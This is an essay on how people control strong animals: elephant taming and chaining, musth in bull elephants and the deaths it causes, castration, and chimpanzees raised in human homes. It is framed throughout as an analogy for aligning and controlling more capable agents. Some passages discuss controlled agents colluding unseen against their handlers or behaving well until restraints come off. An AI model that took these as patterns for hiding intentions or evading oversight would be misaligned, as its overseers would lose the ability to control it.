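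When Crawley, Nandar and colleagues asked 164 mahouts whether a calf could be tamed with rewards and no punishment, 60% said no, and most of them feared for mahouts' safety. An earlier survey, *Investigating changes within the handling system of the largest semi-captive population* (Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues, 2019), found that only 34% ruled out taming by reward alone, and that more experienced handlers were more open to it. The results may differ because the later survey questioned people who were taking part in taming at the time.

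Since commercial logging ended in 2016, the Myanma Timber Enterprise has begun to combine reward training with traditional methods, according to *Cooperating elephants mitigate competition until the stakes get too high*, a study of nine of its elephants.

### Hooks, chains and other elephants

A mahout's main tool is the ankus, a short stick with a metal hook at the end. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Elephant Care Manual for Mahouts and Camp Managers* (2005), the mahout presses the hook on particular spots on the elephant's body, and the elephant has learned what pressure on each spot means, such as stop, kneel or turn left. The manual tells mahouts never to strike an elephant with the hook's point, and to choose a hook that does not easily pierce the skin. Not everyone follows this advice, and Nigam and Pandey link improper use of the ankus to eye injuries. Like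 a horse's bit, the hook can hurt, but a well-trained elephant should need only a light touch.

The ankus works only while the mahout is present, so mahouts rely on chains at night. The FAO says chains are the only equipment that lets a mahout leave an elephant and be certain that it will not escape. Hobbles fasten the front feet together like handcuffs and slow the elephant down. A tethering chain, 20 to 30 metres long, joins one front foot to a tree. Elephants that forage overnight near Indian forest camps wear hobbles and drag a chain weighing 80 to 100 kg, which makes the animals easier to find in the morning.

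Chains do not reliably hold every elephant. Some elephants unscrew the bolt that closes the chain, holding it steady with a foot and turning it with the trunk, so their mahouts have to wire it shut. Others try to break the chain by wrapping it around their tusks or body and pulling, or by running against it. For elephants that keep trying to get free, the manual describes hobbles with half-inch spikes that dig in only when the elephant pulls hard. It argues that these are kinder than a beating because the elephant can stop the pain by standing still, whereas it may not understand why a mahout is hitting it. But the manual says that only experts should use them, and for no more than a day or so.

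People depend heavily on trained elephants, called kumkis, to handle a newly caught one. Kumkis push the captive into the kraal, hem it in on walks and block a calf's view of its mother. The camps in Myanmar use about one kumki per calf, partly to keep the mahouts out of the calf's reach. No ordinary group of people could do these jobs by strength alone, but once they have tamed one elephant, they can use it to help control others that are just as strong.

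Mahouts use trained elephants called kumkis to control a new captive. A teamster does much the same on a smaller scale by yoking a young ox to an experienced one. Using kumkis is riskier. If four of them sided with the captive, nobody in the camp could physically stop them. They could even signal to each other unnoticed, because elephants communicate partly through very low sounds and ground vibrations that people cannot detect without instruments. But they would need to work out what the mahouts were trying to do and plan a response together, which elephants do not seem able to do. Kumkis therefore make up for the mahouts' lack of strength, but the arrangement still depends on people being the better planners.

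### The elephant tied by a thin rope

In a popular story, trainers tie a calf with a rope it cannot break, and the calf struggles until it gives up. When it is grown it could snap the rope easily, but it never tries because it still believes it can't.

Parts of this are plausible. Conroy gave much the same explanation for oxen that have never broken loose, and elephants in Karnataka stop fighting the kraal after they fail to get out. The FAO also says mahouts can use lighter chains on elephants that never fight them.

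However, the story is not true of grown elephants in general. The same manual says that many elephants repeatedly try to break their chains, and it calls many logging elephants "true experts" at it. Mahouts normally use chain about 6 mm thick for calves and 13 mm for adults, but adults would not need thicker chain if a lesson learned as a calf lasted for life. The manual also warns against using worn chains or tying elephants to small trees, because many "will sense the weakness" and struggle when they would have stood quietly with a stronger restraint. These elephants seem to be judging the chain they are wearing now. Elephants are also more likely to fight the chain when they are hungry, thirsty or disturbed.

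This evidence comes from mahouts' experience rather than an experiment, and some elephants may well have given up for good. A fair test would compare adults that were tied as calves with adults that never were, using ropes they could all break. An elephant standing quietly on a thin rope is weak evidence by itself, because it may have plenty to eat and no wish to leave.

### Fear or attachment

Welfare campaigners think that elephants obey because people have hurt them. According to *Welfare Assessment and Activities of Captive Elephants in Thailand*, they believe that riding and the ankus are always cruel, and that every elephant in the riding and show business has been brutally trained. McLean, who works with mahouts, agrees that punishment is a serious problem. He says it makes elephants anxious and slow to learn, and blames it for later attacks on mahouts.

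Mahouts acknowledge that taming is hard on the calf. Crawley, Nandar and colleagues asked 163 of them how they felt about seeing a calf in the chest band. 63% felt pity but thought it necessary, and another 21% felt sad. The mahouts disagreed about the purpose of the rubbing and singing. About half said it makes calves "clever", which generally means obedient. Another 29% said it helps to dominate the calves, and 19% mentioned trust or getting the calf used to mahouts' voices and touch.

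Some trainers would not see fear and attachment as alternatives. *Historical Account of Managing Overabundant Wild Asian Elephants in Myanmar* reports a belief among Burmese trainers that a bond can form through the elephant's submission, once the taming is over. The routine in the kraal could produce both fear and attachment, because the elephant learns that resistance fails and then comes to depend for food on the person it has to obey.

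Elephants' behavior when they could leave is better evidence. Mahouts hobble them at night, so they evidently do not trust attachment to bring the elephants back, and some in Myanmar complain that their elephants are hard to collect from the forest. However, Nigam and Pandey report that cows in season sometimes leave camp to join wild bulls and return later, occasionally with a calf. Fear of the mahout can hardly explain their return. Attachment to him might, but so might food, habit or the company of the other camp elephants.

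Liehrmann and colleagues tested 52 elephants belonging to the Myanma Timber Enterprise to see how much their obedience depends on knowing the person who gives the command. In the first test, a mahout called the elephant across ordinary ground marked with planks. In the second, the mahout walked across a silver plastic sheet, six metres by three, and called the elephant from the far side. Ten of the elephants were tested with a mahout they had never worked with, because their own was away.

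On ordinary ground 82% came when called, and it made no detectable difference whether they knew the mahout. Only 38% of those that had passed this test would step onto the plastic, and here familiarity did seem to matter:

| Mahout who called | Elephants that crossed the plastic |
|---|---|
| Stranger | 1 of 7 |
| Known for less than a year | 7 of 20 |
| Known for more than a year | 7 of 14 |

Only the difference between strangers and mahouts who had worked with their elephant for more than a year was statistically significant, and its size is very uncertain because there were so few elephants. The researchers did not assign mahouts at random, and pairs that got on badly may have split up within the first year. A mahout's total experience with elephants had no detectable effect.

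Liehrmann and colleagues suggest that trust explains the result. That is reasonable, but an elephant might also have learned that this particular mahout punishes refusals, so the experiment does not settle the dispute. It gives clearer evidence that routine obedience was a poor guide to what an elephant would do in a strange situation. Every elephant over 20 came when called across ordinary ground, but four of the five retired elephants refused to cross the plastic.

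Elephants probably obey out of both fear and attachment, in proportions that vary with the elephant and the mahout. Force clearly helps to stop a newly captured elephant from fighting, but fear alone seems unlikely to keep an elephant cooperating for decades with someone who is so often within reach of its trunk.

### What happens when mahouts leave

A strong kraal would hold an elephant even if the elephant understood the kraal's purpose. A mahout on an elephant's neck has much less protection. Some elephants have learned to throw their riders by shaking their necks, and a few can do it by twitching their skin. A working elephant could often refuse, and its mahout depends on knowing that animal well enough to anticipate trouble.

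Mahouts have passed this knowledge down for many generations. Some of it is in old Sanskrit texts, but they learn most of it by watching and helping older mahouts. Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues interviewed 210 current handlers in Myanmar and 23 people with at least ten years in the industry to see how well this system was working there. The typical mahout was 22, had three years' experience, and had spent only 12 months with his current elephant. Mahouts are supposed to serve a two-year apprenticeship, but only 17% had served any apprenticeship, and it typically lasted two months.

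The survey cites an estimate that a mahout needs three years to understand an elephant's behaviour and eight to develop trust. Few mahouts in Myanmar now seem likely to stay that long with one animal. Each departure matters because 44% of the elephants reportedly obeyed only their own mahout. Some mahouts may also misread their elephants. Researchers usually interpret head-shaking at an approaching person, or hitting the ground with the trunk, as a threat, but 42% of mahouts described these signals as normal or friendly. These mahouts may be right about their own elephants, since such behaviour could be ordinary in this population.

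Most of the 23 veterans said that mahouts used to be older and more experienced. The survey of current mahouts can't confirm the change, because it shows only that they are inexperienced now. Nostalgia alone doesn't explain the veterans' answers, since most of them also said that people used to treat elephants worse. Likely causes of the turnover include better-paid jobs in the cities and easier travel to them.

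By 2005 the FAO was warning that mahouts were losing their skills, and it expected poorer control of bulls to be the first sign. Horse riders have an advantage over their horses because they learn techniques passed down by earlier riders, but a young mahout may have to start from the beginning. Timber elephants in Myanmar work until they are 55, so an old one may have spent decades learning about mahouts, while its current mahout has typically handled two elephants.

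## Musth, rut and other states in which trained males attack

A mahout can also lose control of a male elephant because the elephant's body changes. Adult males periodically come into musth, a state of very high testosterone and raised aggression in which many stop obeying people they have obeyed for years. The word comes from the Persian *mast*, meaning "intoxicated". Musth is normal in a healthy bull and improves his rank among other males and his access to females. A young bull in musth may win mates from an older one that usually dominates him.

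### Signs, duration and hormones

*Guidelines on management and care of captive Elephant bulls in Musth* (Brown, Corea and colleagues, 2022) divides musth into four stages. In pre-musth, the temporal glands, between the eye and the ear, begin to swell, and the bull occasionally defies his mahout. His testosterone is two or three times its usual level. In early musth, the glands discharge a smelly fluid and he becomes more aggressive and erratic. In full musth, the fluid is thick and tar-like, he dribbles urine constantly, and his androgens (testosterone and related hormones) reach ten to twenty times their usual level. Many bulls ignore commands and attack people or other elephants. Nigam and Pandey warn that a bull in this state may react violently to the sound of his mahout's voice, which normally helps to direct him. In post-musth, the fluid dries up and he gradually returns to his usual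 behaviour.

Some bulls stay manageable throughout musth. Brown and colleagues say this is especially true of bulls that get on well with their mahouts. The relationship may well help, but naturally calm bulls are also easier to get on with.

In the wild, a dominant bull is in musth for about 30 to 45 days, often at the same time each year. Musth usually lasts longer in captive bulls. *Hormonal variation and temporal dynamics of musth in Asian elephants* (LaDue, Hunt and colleagues, 2023) tracked 26 males in American zoos and recorded episodes of 22 to 210 days, averaging 92. Rich food may be one reason. *Characterization of Longitudinal Testosterone, Cortisol, and Musth in Male Asian Elephants* (Glaeser, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) followed four bulls at the Oregon Zoo for 9 to 22 years. Keepers there noticed that returning a bull to full rations right after musth could trigger it again.

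Researchers often measure androgens in dung, since taking blood from a bull in musth is difficult. These are three sets of results, in nanograms (billionths of a gram) per gram of dung:

| | Outside musth | In musth |
|---|---|---|
| Four males in south Indian zoos, range | 13–37 | 254–738 |
| 17 males in US zoos, average | 58 | 394 |
| 20 males in Sri Lanka, average | 3.8 | 10.2 |

The Indian figures come from a 2014 study of twelve zoo elephants, as reported in *Sacred assault* (Suchitra, 2014). The study's abstract, reprinted in Faunalytics' *Assessment Of Three Captive Asian Elephants In Zoos*, confirms the rise but gives no hormone levels. In these four males, the lowest hormone level in musth was almost seven times the highest level outside it, which would make musth very easy to diagnose.

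Other researchers have found it harder to identify musth from testosterone. LaDue and colleagues also found a roughly sevenfold difference between the averages, but some readings reached 566 outside musth and some were as low as 21 during it. Weerasekera, Medawala and colleagues (2025), in *Faecal Testosterone Concentration in Sri Lankan Bull Elephants During Musth*, measured much lower levels overall. Their highest musth reading was below the lowest non-musth reading in India, presumably because the laboratories used different methods. Average testosterone also varied almost fourfold between dominant bulls of similar age at the Oregon Zoo. A single reading therefore means little unless the vet knows what is usual for that elephant and that laboratory.

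Captivity may make musth more stressful. Ghosal, Ganswindt and colleagues (2013) found in *Endocrine Correlates of Musth in Free-Ranging Asian Elephants* that wild bulls' testosterone rose in musth but their stress hormones did not. In the Indian zoos, stress hormones rose around musth in three of the four males. Glaeser and colleagues mention a suggestion that the increase came from how keepers manage bulls in musth. But stress hormones also rose in the blood of the Oregon bulls, so the question is still open.

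### The deaths at Koyilandy

On 13 February 2025, the last day of a festival at the Manakulangara temple in Koyilandy, Kerala, firecrackers went off very close to two elephants, Peethambaran and Gokul. Peethambaran charged Gokul, and both crashed into an old building where many women had gathered to watch a ritual. According to The Hindu's *Captive elephant involved in Kozhikode temple tragedy was close to musth*, one of the elephants trampled a woman, Leela, and two other people, Ammukkutty and Rajan, died when the building collapsed. More than thirty people were injured.

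R. Keerthi, the forest conservator who investigated, reported that Peethambaran's blood contained more than 15 nanograms of testosterone per millilitre, compared with a normal range of 1.84 to 5.35. Gokul's level was not in the musth range. Onmanorama (2025) reported that Peethambaran was in musth, while The Hindu reported that he was very likely about to enter it. The Hindu's version fits the test result slightly better. Fifteen is about three times the top of the normal range, which resembles pre-musth, and Glaeser and colleagues cite a threshold of about 50 for full musth. But 15 is only a minimum, and the district's chief veterinary officer warned that testosterone alone cannot confirm musth.

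Musth was probably not the only cause. Peethambaran had attacked other elephants before, and his mahouts knew that fireworks upset him. They had asked the temple authorities to warn them of any fireworks in time to tie him up properly. On the day, neither elephant was in chains. The temple authorities asked the mahouts to line the elephants up closer together, although the permit specified a minimum distance. Three months earlier, the Kerala High Court had ordered a gap of three metres between festival elephants (Onmanorama, *Koyilandy temple mishap*, 2025).

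State rules ban elephants in musth from festivals, but a vet had certified Peethambaran as fit, and the district committee relied on the certificate when it approved the procession. Keerthi recommended banning firecrackers within earshot of elephants and testing elephants' testosterone before issuing certificates. The firecracker ban seems more useful, because it would work even when a vet misreads the test and would also protect people from elephants that are frightened but not in musth.

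Gokul died that October. Peethambaran had gored him badly. Kerala Kaumudi reported that the temple board that kept Gokul had recently suspended two of his mahouts for beating him.

### How many people Kerala's elephants kill

Kerala's main festival season runs from about October to April, and musth in Asia is most common between October and February. Elephant owners told The New Indian Express in 2025 that more than half of the state's 338 captive tuskers are in musth during the season. That leaves roughly 150 to attend more than 1,500 festivals. In 2014, Suchitra reported that contractors charged 50,000 to 100,000 rupees a day for an elephant, so they had a strong reason to overlook signs of musth. According to IPS's *Kerala Has Elephantine Problems* (2009), activists counted 56 elephants with clear signs of musth working in a single season.

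Elephants killed 14 people in Kerala between October 2008 and early March 2009, including nine mahouts, IPS reported. V. K. Venkitachalam, a longtime campaigner against the use of elephants at festivals, told IPS that elephants had killed 70 mahouts between 2006 and 2008. With about 700 captive elephants in the state, that would be roughly one mahout a year for every thirty elephants.

The government's figures can be much lower than those of Venkitachalam's group. In 2015 the forest minister told the state assembly that nine captive elephants had turned violent and three people had died between November 2014 and April 2015. Using newspaper reports from across the state, Venkitachalam's group counted ten deaths since 1 January, and 1,868 incidents involving 308 elephants.

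The difference in periods does not explain the gap in deaths between the two counts. Deccan Chronicle's *A jumbo gap in Kerala’s violence data* (2015) describes five deaths between 11 January and 27 March, all within the minister's period. His figure looks too low even if he counted only deaths connected with festivals. That would exclude C. Gopakumar, a vet killed by an elephant he was trying to sedate, but the other four deaths all involved temples or elephants used in temple festivals.

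The counts of nine and 308 violent elephants probably use different definitions of "violent". Suchitra had put the number of captive elephants left in Kerala at 336 the year before, so the activists' figure of 308 would include nearly all of them. The activists may have counted any occasion when an elephant briefly got out of control. Neither count separates attacks in musth from attacks by elephants that were frightened, exhausted or mistreated, so nobody can use them to work out how many people musth kills.

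### What handlers do during musth

Handlers first try to spot musth early. Brown and colleagues advise them to record every episode, including when it began and how aggressive the bull became, so that they can predict the next one. An experienced mahout often notices disobedience before the glands start to leak, and behaviour usually changed first at the Oregon Zoo too.

The mahout then chains the bull to a strong tree, stops working him, and throws him fodder from a distance. Brown and colleagues recommend a long chain in a shady part of the forest with water, or a strong enclosure. Many handlers use short chains instead. Some also starve or beat the bull, believing this will control him or end musth sooner. Brown and colleagues say such treatment makes bulls more aggressive, and withholding water can damage their kidneys.

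A chained bull elephant is still dangerous to approach. Telangana Today reports that an elephant called Skandan, in musth and tied up for months at a priest's house in Haripad, Kerala, attacked twice in one day, killing his chief handler, Muralidharan Nair, and critically injuring another mahout. The Oregon Zoo avoids this danger by never letting keepers and bulls share a space. Its keepers have trained the elephants to cooperate when they take blood, but they don't rely on that cooperation for their safety.

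According to Brown and colleagues, many killings by captive bulls happen in the two weeks after the signs of musth disappear, while testosterone is still falling. Nigam and Pandey advise mahouts to keep restraining chains on the bull whenever they move him during this time.

If a bull breaks loose, a vet may shoot him with a dart containing xylazine, a sedative. The drug takes full effect in 35 to 45 minutes, and even then the bull stays on his feet while people put nooses around his legs. Brown and colleagues suggest that someone other than his mahout should do this, since he may be particularly aggressive towards the mahout. Sedation is dangerous even for experts. Gopakumar had successfully tranquillised at least 150 elephants before an elephant killed him.

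### Rut and hand-reared bulls

Many other male mammals become more aggressive during a mating season called the rut. Red deer stags roar and fight each other in autumn, and a hand-reared stag may attack people too, because he has no fear of them. Male camels usually come into rut in the cooler months. They froth at the mouth, lose their appetite and leak dark fluid from glands behind the head, and a camel that is manageable for the rest of the year may bite its handler.

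Domestic bulls can breed all year, so a farmer has no particular season to watch for. Farms keep far fewer bulls than cows, but bulls cause a disproportionate share of deaths from cattle.

How people rear a bull seems to affect how dangerous he becomes. In Farmers Weekly's *Dominance controlled in groups*, the American animal scientist Temple Grandin cites a trial, probably Price and Wallach's 1990 experiment with hand-reared Hereford bulls, in which 75% of bulls reared alone threatened their handlers. Of 1,000 bulls reared by their mothers, only one attacked anyone. These figures exaggerate the difference, because threats are much more common than attacks. The bulls reared by their mothers had both milk from a cow and the company of cattle, so this comparison alone cannot show which mattered.

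Grandin thinks a bull's behavior toward people depends on the company he was reared in. She says a bull calf reared alone comes to treat people as his own herd, and when he grows up he tries to dominate them as he would other cattle. She advises farmers to pen bull calves with other calves from six weeks of age. *Preventing Bull Accidents*, a guide on her website, also attributes attacks to habits that people teach by accident. For instance, pressing on a calf's forehead encourages him to butt. A bull about to attack usually stands sideways to show his size, and the guide recommends culling any bull that does this to the milkers.

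This complicates Conroy's advice to start training oxen as young calves. Oxen are usually castrated, and if they weren't, early familiarity with people might make them more dangerous as adults. People who raised chimpanzees at home had a similar problem when the animals reached adolescence.

### Castration

Castration is the most common way to make male farm animals safer. It removes the testes, which produce most of a male's testosterone, and so weakens his urge to fight rivals and look for mates. *Patterns and frequency of social interactions in young grazing bulls and steers* (Hinch, Lynch and Thwaites, 1982) reports that in two herds of young Hereford cattle, bulls generally interacted with one another more than steers (castrated males) did, except in grooming and running. This is only indirect evidence about how they treat people, but farmers and teamsters have relied on castration for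 thousands of years and are unlikely to be wrong about its general effect.

Training gives an animal a reason not to act on an urge, whereas castration weakens the urge itself. That makes castration closer to alignment than a chain or a nose ring is, but the alignment is very limited, because weakening an unwanted urge does not make the animal care about ploughing. People also need control of the animal first, which is much easier when it is small. An ox that somehow learned why people had castrated him might resent it, but the castration would still work because his testosterone would stay low.

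Elephants are hard to castrate because their testes lie deep inside the abdomen. The nearest practical equivalent is a vaccine that makes the immune system block a hormone needed to produce testosterone. Vets in Thailand and Sri Lanka gave it to bulls about two months before they expected musth. Depending on the bull, it delayed musth by two to six months, shortened it, or prevented it for that year. Repeated use may leave a bull permanently infertile. Some bulls still showed signs of musth even though their testosterone fell, and Brown and colleagues suggest that these bulls had learned the behaviour. If so, lowering a bull's testosterone after years of aggression may be too late to change his habits.

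Leuprolide, a drug that suppresses the same hormonal system, has also worked in at least one elephant. In *Control of Musth in an Asian Elephant Bull*, de Oliveira, West and colleagues found that early signs of musth stopped within three days after 10 of 12 injections, but they too warn that the drug may permanently affect fertility. Brown and colleagues want vets to use such drugs only when somebody's safety or the bull's welfare is at stake, partly because many have never been fully tested in elephants. Owners may be less careful. The New World reports suspicions that someone force-fed drugs of this kind to Ganapathi, a 16-year-old bull in India who developed a kidney infection and died within months.

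### The young elephants at Pilanesberg

Between 1992 and 1997, young male African elephants killed about 50 white rhinoceroses in Pilanesberg National Park, South Africa. According to the Mail & Guardian, about 20 of the rhinos died in 1994, most of them within two months. These elephants were untrained, but their case suggests another way to manage musth.

The park's managers had brought in young elephants from Kruger National Park and elsewhere because adult bulls were too hard to transport, so the young males grew up without older ones. They first came into musth at about 18, ten years earlier than usual. Van Dyk, who investigated the killings, thought that older bulls normally suppress musth in younger ones and ease them into it over several years. According to Save the Elephants, the park considered controlling the young males' musth artificially or castrating them, but decided to bring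 in older bulls instead.

The killings stopped after six older bull elephants arrived. Rob Slotow, a biologist at the University of Natal, and his colleagues published the result in *Nature* in 2000. Slotow later warned in Living on Earth's *Delinquent Elephants* that elephant populations in East Africa might develop similar problems, because poachers had killed most of their older animals.

The killings came in bursts and the young males were getting older, so the killings might have stopped for some other reason. But much the same thing happened in a second park, which makes coincidence much less likely. *Killing of black and white rhinoceroses by African elephants in Hluhluwe-Umfolozi Park* describes how young bulls from Kruger had also been killing rhinos there. Ten older bulls joined them in May 2000, and elephants killed only two rhinos between September 2000 and October 2001.

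It is less clear how the older bulls did it. In American zoos, LaDue and colleagues found that males who spent more time near other males had lower androgen levels but longer episodes of musth. The older bulls were bigger than the young ones and belonged to the same species. People only had to recognise the problem and truck the older bulls in, so the parks are poor evidence that a weaker party can restrain a stronger one directly.

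### How far handlers can prepare

A mahout who has worked safely with a bull elephant for eleven months has learned how it behaves at ordinary testosterone levels. This is weak evidence of how it will behave in the twelfth month, when it is in musth and may want different things and care less about punishment. More training in the other eleven months may help, but relying on it would be unwise.

Musth has visible signs and tends to return at about the same time each year, so the mahout can prepare. The signs are least reliable in young bulls, because the mahout has no earlier episodes to go by and the fluid sometimes blocks the gland instead of leaking out. Other changes give less warning. Thechikottukavu Ramachandran, a festival elephant, had never disobeyed his mahout until about 1996, when he became increasingly restless. In January 2013 he killed three women during a procession. Suchitra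 links the change to the stress of festival work. That stress does not come at a set time of year or make the glands leak.

A bull that understood what his mahout was doing would be harder to manage, because he could behave perfectly as musth approached and keep doing so until the chain came off. But he probably could not stop his glands from leaking, and a strong enough chain would still hold him. A mahout who tied him up based on the glands and the calendar would not need to trust his behaviour.

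## Chimpanzees raised as children in human homes

Handlers do not trust a good upbringing to keep a bull elephant safe in musth. From 1931, several American psychologists gave upbringing a much larger role with chimpanzees. They tried cross-fostering, raising an infant of one species in the home of another, and relied on affection, example and praise far more than mahouts or teamsters do. Chimpanzees are also closer to people in general reasoning than horses or oxen are, so these homes were a favorable test of whether upbringing alone could align a wild species with people.

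### Why psychologists tried it

The psychologist Winthrop Kellogg was interested in stories of children who had grown up among animals. Two girls had reportedly been found in a wolf's den in India. One later learned about a hundred words and the other never spoke, though many people now doubt the story. The usual explanation was that such children had been mentally deficient from birth, but Kellogg suspected they had been normal and learned to be wild. To test this directly, he would have had to abandon a healthy baby in the jungle, which *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) calls "morally outrageous". So he and his wife Luella reversed the experiment and put a wild animal in a civilised home. If an ape and a child grew up in the same surroundings, any lasting differences between them would presumably come from heredity.

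*From Bottle-Fed Chimp to Bottlenose Dolphin* (Benjamin and Bruce, 1982) describes the strict conditions Kellogg set. The ape had to be as young as possible, and people had to treat it as a child all day. Nobody was allowed to feed it from a dish on the floor or scratch it behind the ears.

Other psychologists mainly wanted to know whether a chimpanzee could learn to talk. A chapter in *How Animals Communicate* traces this interest to Lightner Witmer, who tested a performing chimpanzee called Peter in 1909. Peter could open locks with keys, hammer in nails and whisper a hoarse "mama". Witmer predicted that scientists would soon raise chimpanzees like children. In Russia, Nadia Kohts kept a young male called Joni from 1913 to 1916 and later compared his development with her son's. Joni never tried to imitate a human voice, but she had given him no special training in speech.

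### Gua and Donald

On 26 June 1931 the Kelloggs brought Gua, a seven-and-a-half-month-old female chimpanzee, home from a research station at Orange Park, Florida. Their son Donald was ten months old. For the next nine months they spent twelve hours a day, seven days a week, raising the two infants together and running tests on them that ranged from blood pressure to obedience.

By the end, Gua could eat with a spoon, drink from a glass and open doors, and she was better than most children her age at warning that she needed the toilet. She kissed people to ask forgiveness. She was also more obedient than Donald, which the Kelloggs attributed partly to her faster growth, since she was physically as mature as a child at least twice her age. They also credited praise, friendly guidance and constant explanation. They never caged or chained her, and they say physical punishment played only a minor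 part.

Some of Gua's obedience came from dependence, however. When she wandered off and Kellogg said "good-bye", she stopped, cried and rushed after him. An infant ape fears losing her carer, so the word worked as a threat even if he did not mean it as one. This is control rather than alignment, and it probably weakens as the ape grows up and needs her carer less.

Gua's understanding is also easy to overestimate. She responded to phrases containing 95 different words, compared with Donald's 107, but the Kelloggs thought both infants heard the longer phrases as whole patterns of sound. In one test, they gave nonsense names to a piece of hose, a chain and a canvas belt. After nearly a hundred trials with each object, neither infant picked the right one much more often than chance.

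Gua never learned to speak, but Donald began imitating her food bark at 14 months, and at 19 months he was using only three words. The Kelloggs advised anyone repeating the experiment to choose a family with several children, all at least a year older than the ape, so that the children would lead. Neither Gua nor Donald intended it, but she had a small influence on a child whose abilities would soon overtake hers.

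### Viki's four words

Keith and Catherine Hayes, also in Florida, took the chimpanzee Viki home a few days after her birth in 1947. They started speech training when she was five months old. According to Mississippi State University's *Viki Says "Mama"*, she took another five months to make a crude sound on command for a reward. The Hayeses then held her lips in the right position, rewarded anything close to the word, and gradually stopped helping. After years of this she could hoarsely say "mama", "papa", "cup" and "up", though she often used them for the wrong thing.

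Viki did much better at other tasks. *Monkey, Monkey*, The Spectator's 1952 review of Catherine Hayes's book, reports that at three Viki compared well with children her age in general ability. At four she faced a lure hanging out of reach from a tree, with a four-foot length of timber as her only tool. Mississippi State University's *Viki Solves Problems* describes the task as suited to a common chimpanzee skill, climbing a pole and leaping from the top. Viki's failure to talk is therefore weak evidence about her intelligence, since chimpanzees have the wrong vocal anatomy for speech and their calls seem very hard to change by training.

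### Washoe, Lucy and Nim learn to sign

Chimpanzees use their hands well, so Allen and Beatrix Gardner of the University of Nevada, Reno, tried teaching them American Sign Language. In June 1966 they began raising Washoe, an infant female, in a caravan in their garden. By the time she left in October 1970, she had learned about 130 signs. The Gardners then raised four more chimpanzees, Moja, Pili, Tatu and Dar, each from within days of birth.

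Lucy went to live with the psychotherapist Maurice Temerlin and his wife Jane in Oklahoma in 1964, when she was two days old. Jane had sedated Lucy's mother with a drugged Coca-Cola. Radiolab's *Lucy* (2010) includes readings from Temerlin's memoir and interviews with people who knew Lucy. At about a year old she was eating at the table with cutlery, and she later dressed herself in skirts. When visitors came, she chose a tea, put the kettle on, and leafed through magazines while they drank it. Temerlin wrote that Lucy comforted Jane when she was upset and brought her food when she was ill. This looks more like real concern than table manners do, but Temerlin thought of Lucy as his daughter and was not a neutral observer.

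Roger Fouts, who had worked with Washoe, taught Lucy to sign. He recalled that she called a watermelon "candy drink" and an old radish "cry hurt food". He also said that Lucy once blamed a student, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, for a mess Lucy had made, and confessed when he challenged her. Savage-Rumbaugh did not see this happen. If Lucy meant to mislead Fouts, that would be important evidence here, but she might just have tried a familiar name in answer to "who?"

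Nim's teachers kept much better records. He was born in November 1973, and from the age of two weeks foster parents and a succession of teachers raised him in New York for Herbert Terrace of Columbia University. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979) counted a sign as learned only if three observers had independently seen Nim use it unprompted and he had also done so on five days in a row. By this standard he knew 125 signs in September 1977. Radiolab gives a figure of about 250 signs for Lucy but does not explain how they were counted.

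Nim's teachers recorded more than 19,000 combinations of signs. At first these seemed to follow rules. He usually put "more" before the thing he wanted, for example. But between the ages of 26 and 45 months his combinations did not get longer on average, whereas a child's sentences do. His longest had sixteen signs, nearly all of them "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Videotapes showed that he was mostly repeating signs his teachers had just made. Terrace and colleagues raise a similar doubt about Washoe, who signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. She may simply have named the water and then the bird.

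Terrace later concluded that Nim signed only to get food, drink and other rewards. If so, his teachers had taught him an effective way to ask for things but had not given him any wish to talk to them.

### Why the projects ended

| Chimpanzee | Foster parents | Dates | Age at the end | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gua | The Kelloggs | 1931–1932 | 16 months | Never stated |
| Viki | The Hayeses | 1947–1954 | About 7 | She died |
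| Washoe | The Gardners | 1966–1970 | About 5 | Uncertain; the Gardners began again with newborns |
| Moja, Pili, Tatu and Dar | The Gardners | 1972–1981 | 2 to 7 | Pili died; the others went to live with Washoe |
| Lucy | The Temerlins | 1964–1977 | 12 | Danger |
| Nim | Terrace's team | 1973–1977 | Nearly 4 | Enough data, danger and probably money |

The Kelloggs never explained why they sent Gua back. Benjamin and Bruce suggest several possible reasons: the Kelloggs were exhausted, they needed time to write their book, Donald was slow to talk, or Gua was becoming strong and unpredictable enough to hurt him by accident.

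The danger is clearest in Lucy's case. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project website says that she became a growing threat to the Temerlins in adolescence and that they kept her in a cage. In 1977 they took her to Gambia to learn to live in the wild.

Nim's project ended for several reasons. Terrace, in *Project Nim*, says he had enough data by September 1977 and thought that Nim would probably injure a teacher seriously if he stayed. He denies that the language experiment's failure was a reason, since he only concluded that it had failed about a year later. This account, which he wrote decades afterwards, doesn't mention money. But when his earlier book about Nim came out, Kirkus Reviews (1979) described a "defeating scramble for funding" that led to a high turnover of volunteer teachers. The turnover may also have made Nim harder to handle, if he constantly had to get used to new people.

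Danger ended one of these projects and helped end another. Most of the projects stopped too early to show that chimpanzees become unmanageable as adults, although people often cite the home-raised apes as proof of this. Only Lucy was still living with her foster parents well into adolescence.

### What changed as they grew up

Even as an infant, Gua was stronger than Donald and more inclined to bite and chew. One of the commands she learned was "don't bite". Nim was usually good-natured, but Terrace says that the slightest provocation could make him aggressive and that he hurt several people as he matured.

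Some of this aggression may have been about rank. A male chimpanzee in the wild rises through the hierarchy as he matures, intimidating the females one at a time before he challenges any adult male. Barbara Smuts, who studied wild chimpanzees in Tanzania, told Radiolab that an adolescent called Goblin did the same to her. He had already dominated nearly all the females, and Smuts was small. He jabbed and punched her as he walked by, and once jumped on her back and rolled down a hill with her. Jane Goodall advised her to ignore him, but he got worse. Finally he tried to steal her raincoat, and she punched him in the face. He ran screaming to the highest-ranking male, who only patted him on the head, and after that Goblin never bothered Smuts again.

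Her punch worked because Goblin was still young and the older male didn't intervene. A punch would be an unreliable way to control a full-grown chimpanzee in a home.

Chimpanzees are also hard to shut in. Gua could open doors as a toddler, and Peter could use keys when he was somewhere between four and six. A family can keep a horse behind a simple gate for years, but a family with a chimpanzee also has to keep the keys out of its reach.

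### How strong a chimpanzee is

Popular accounts often describe chimpanzees as enormously strong. One speaker on Radiolab says an adult is about five times as strong as a human. Experiments in the 1920s suggested that chimpanzees were three or four times as strong as humans relative to body weight, but *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* warns that the experiments used poor methods and that nobody has replicated the results.

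O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution* (2017) and found that chimpanzees outperform people by about 1.5 times on average, relative to body mass. They also tested chimpanzee muscle directly, and its maximum force and power in movement were about 1.35 times those of a similarly sized human muscle, according to UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution*.

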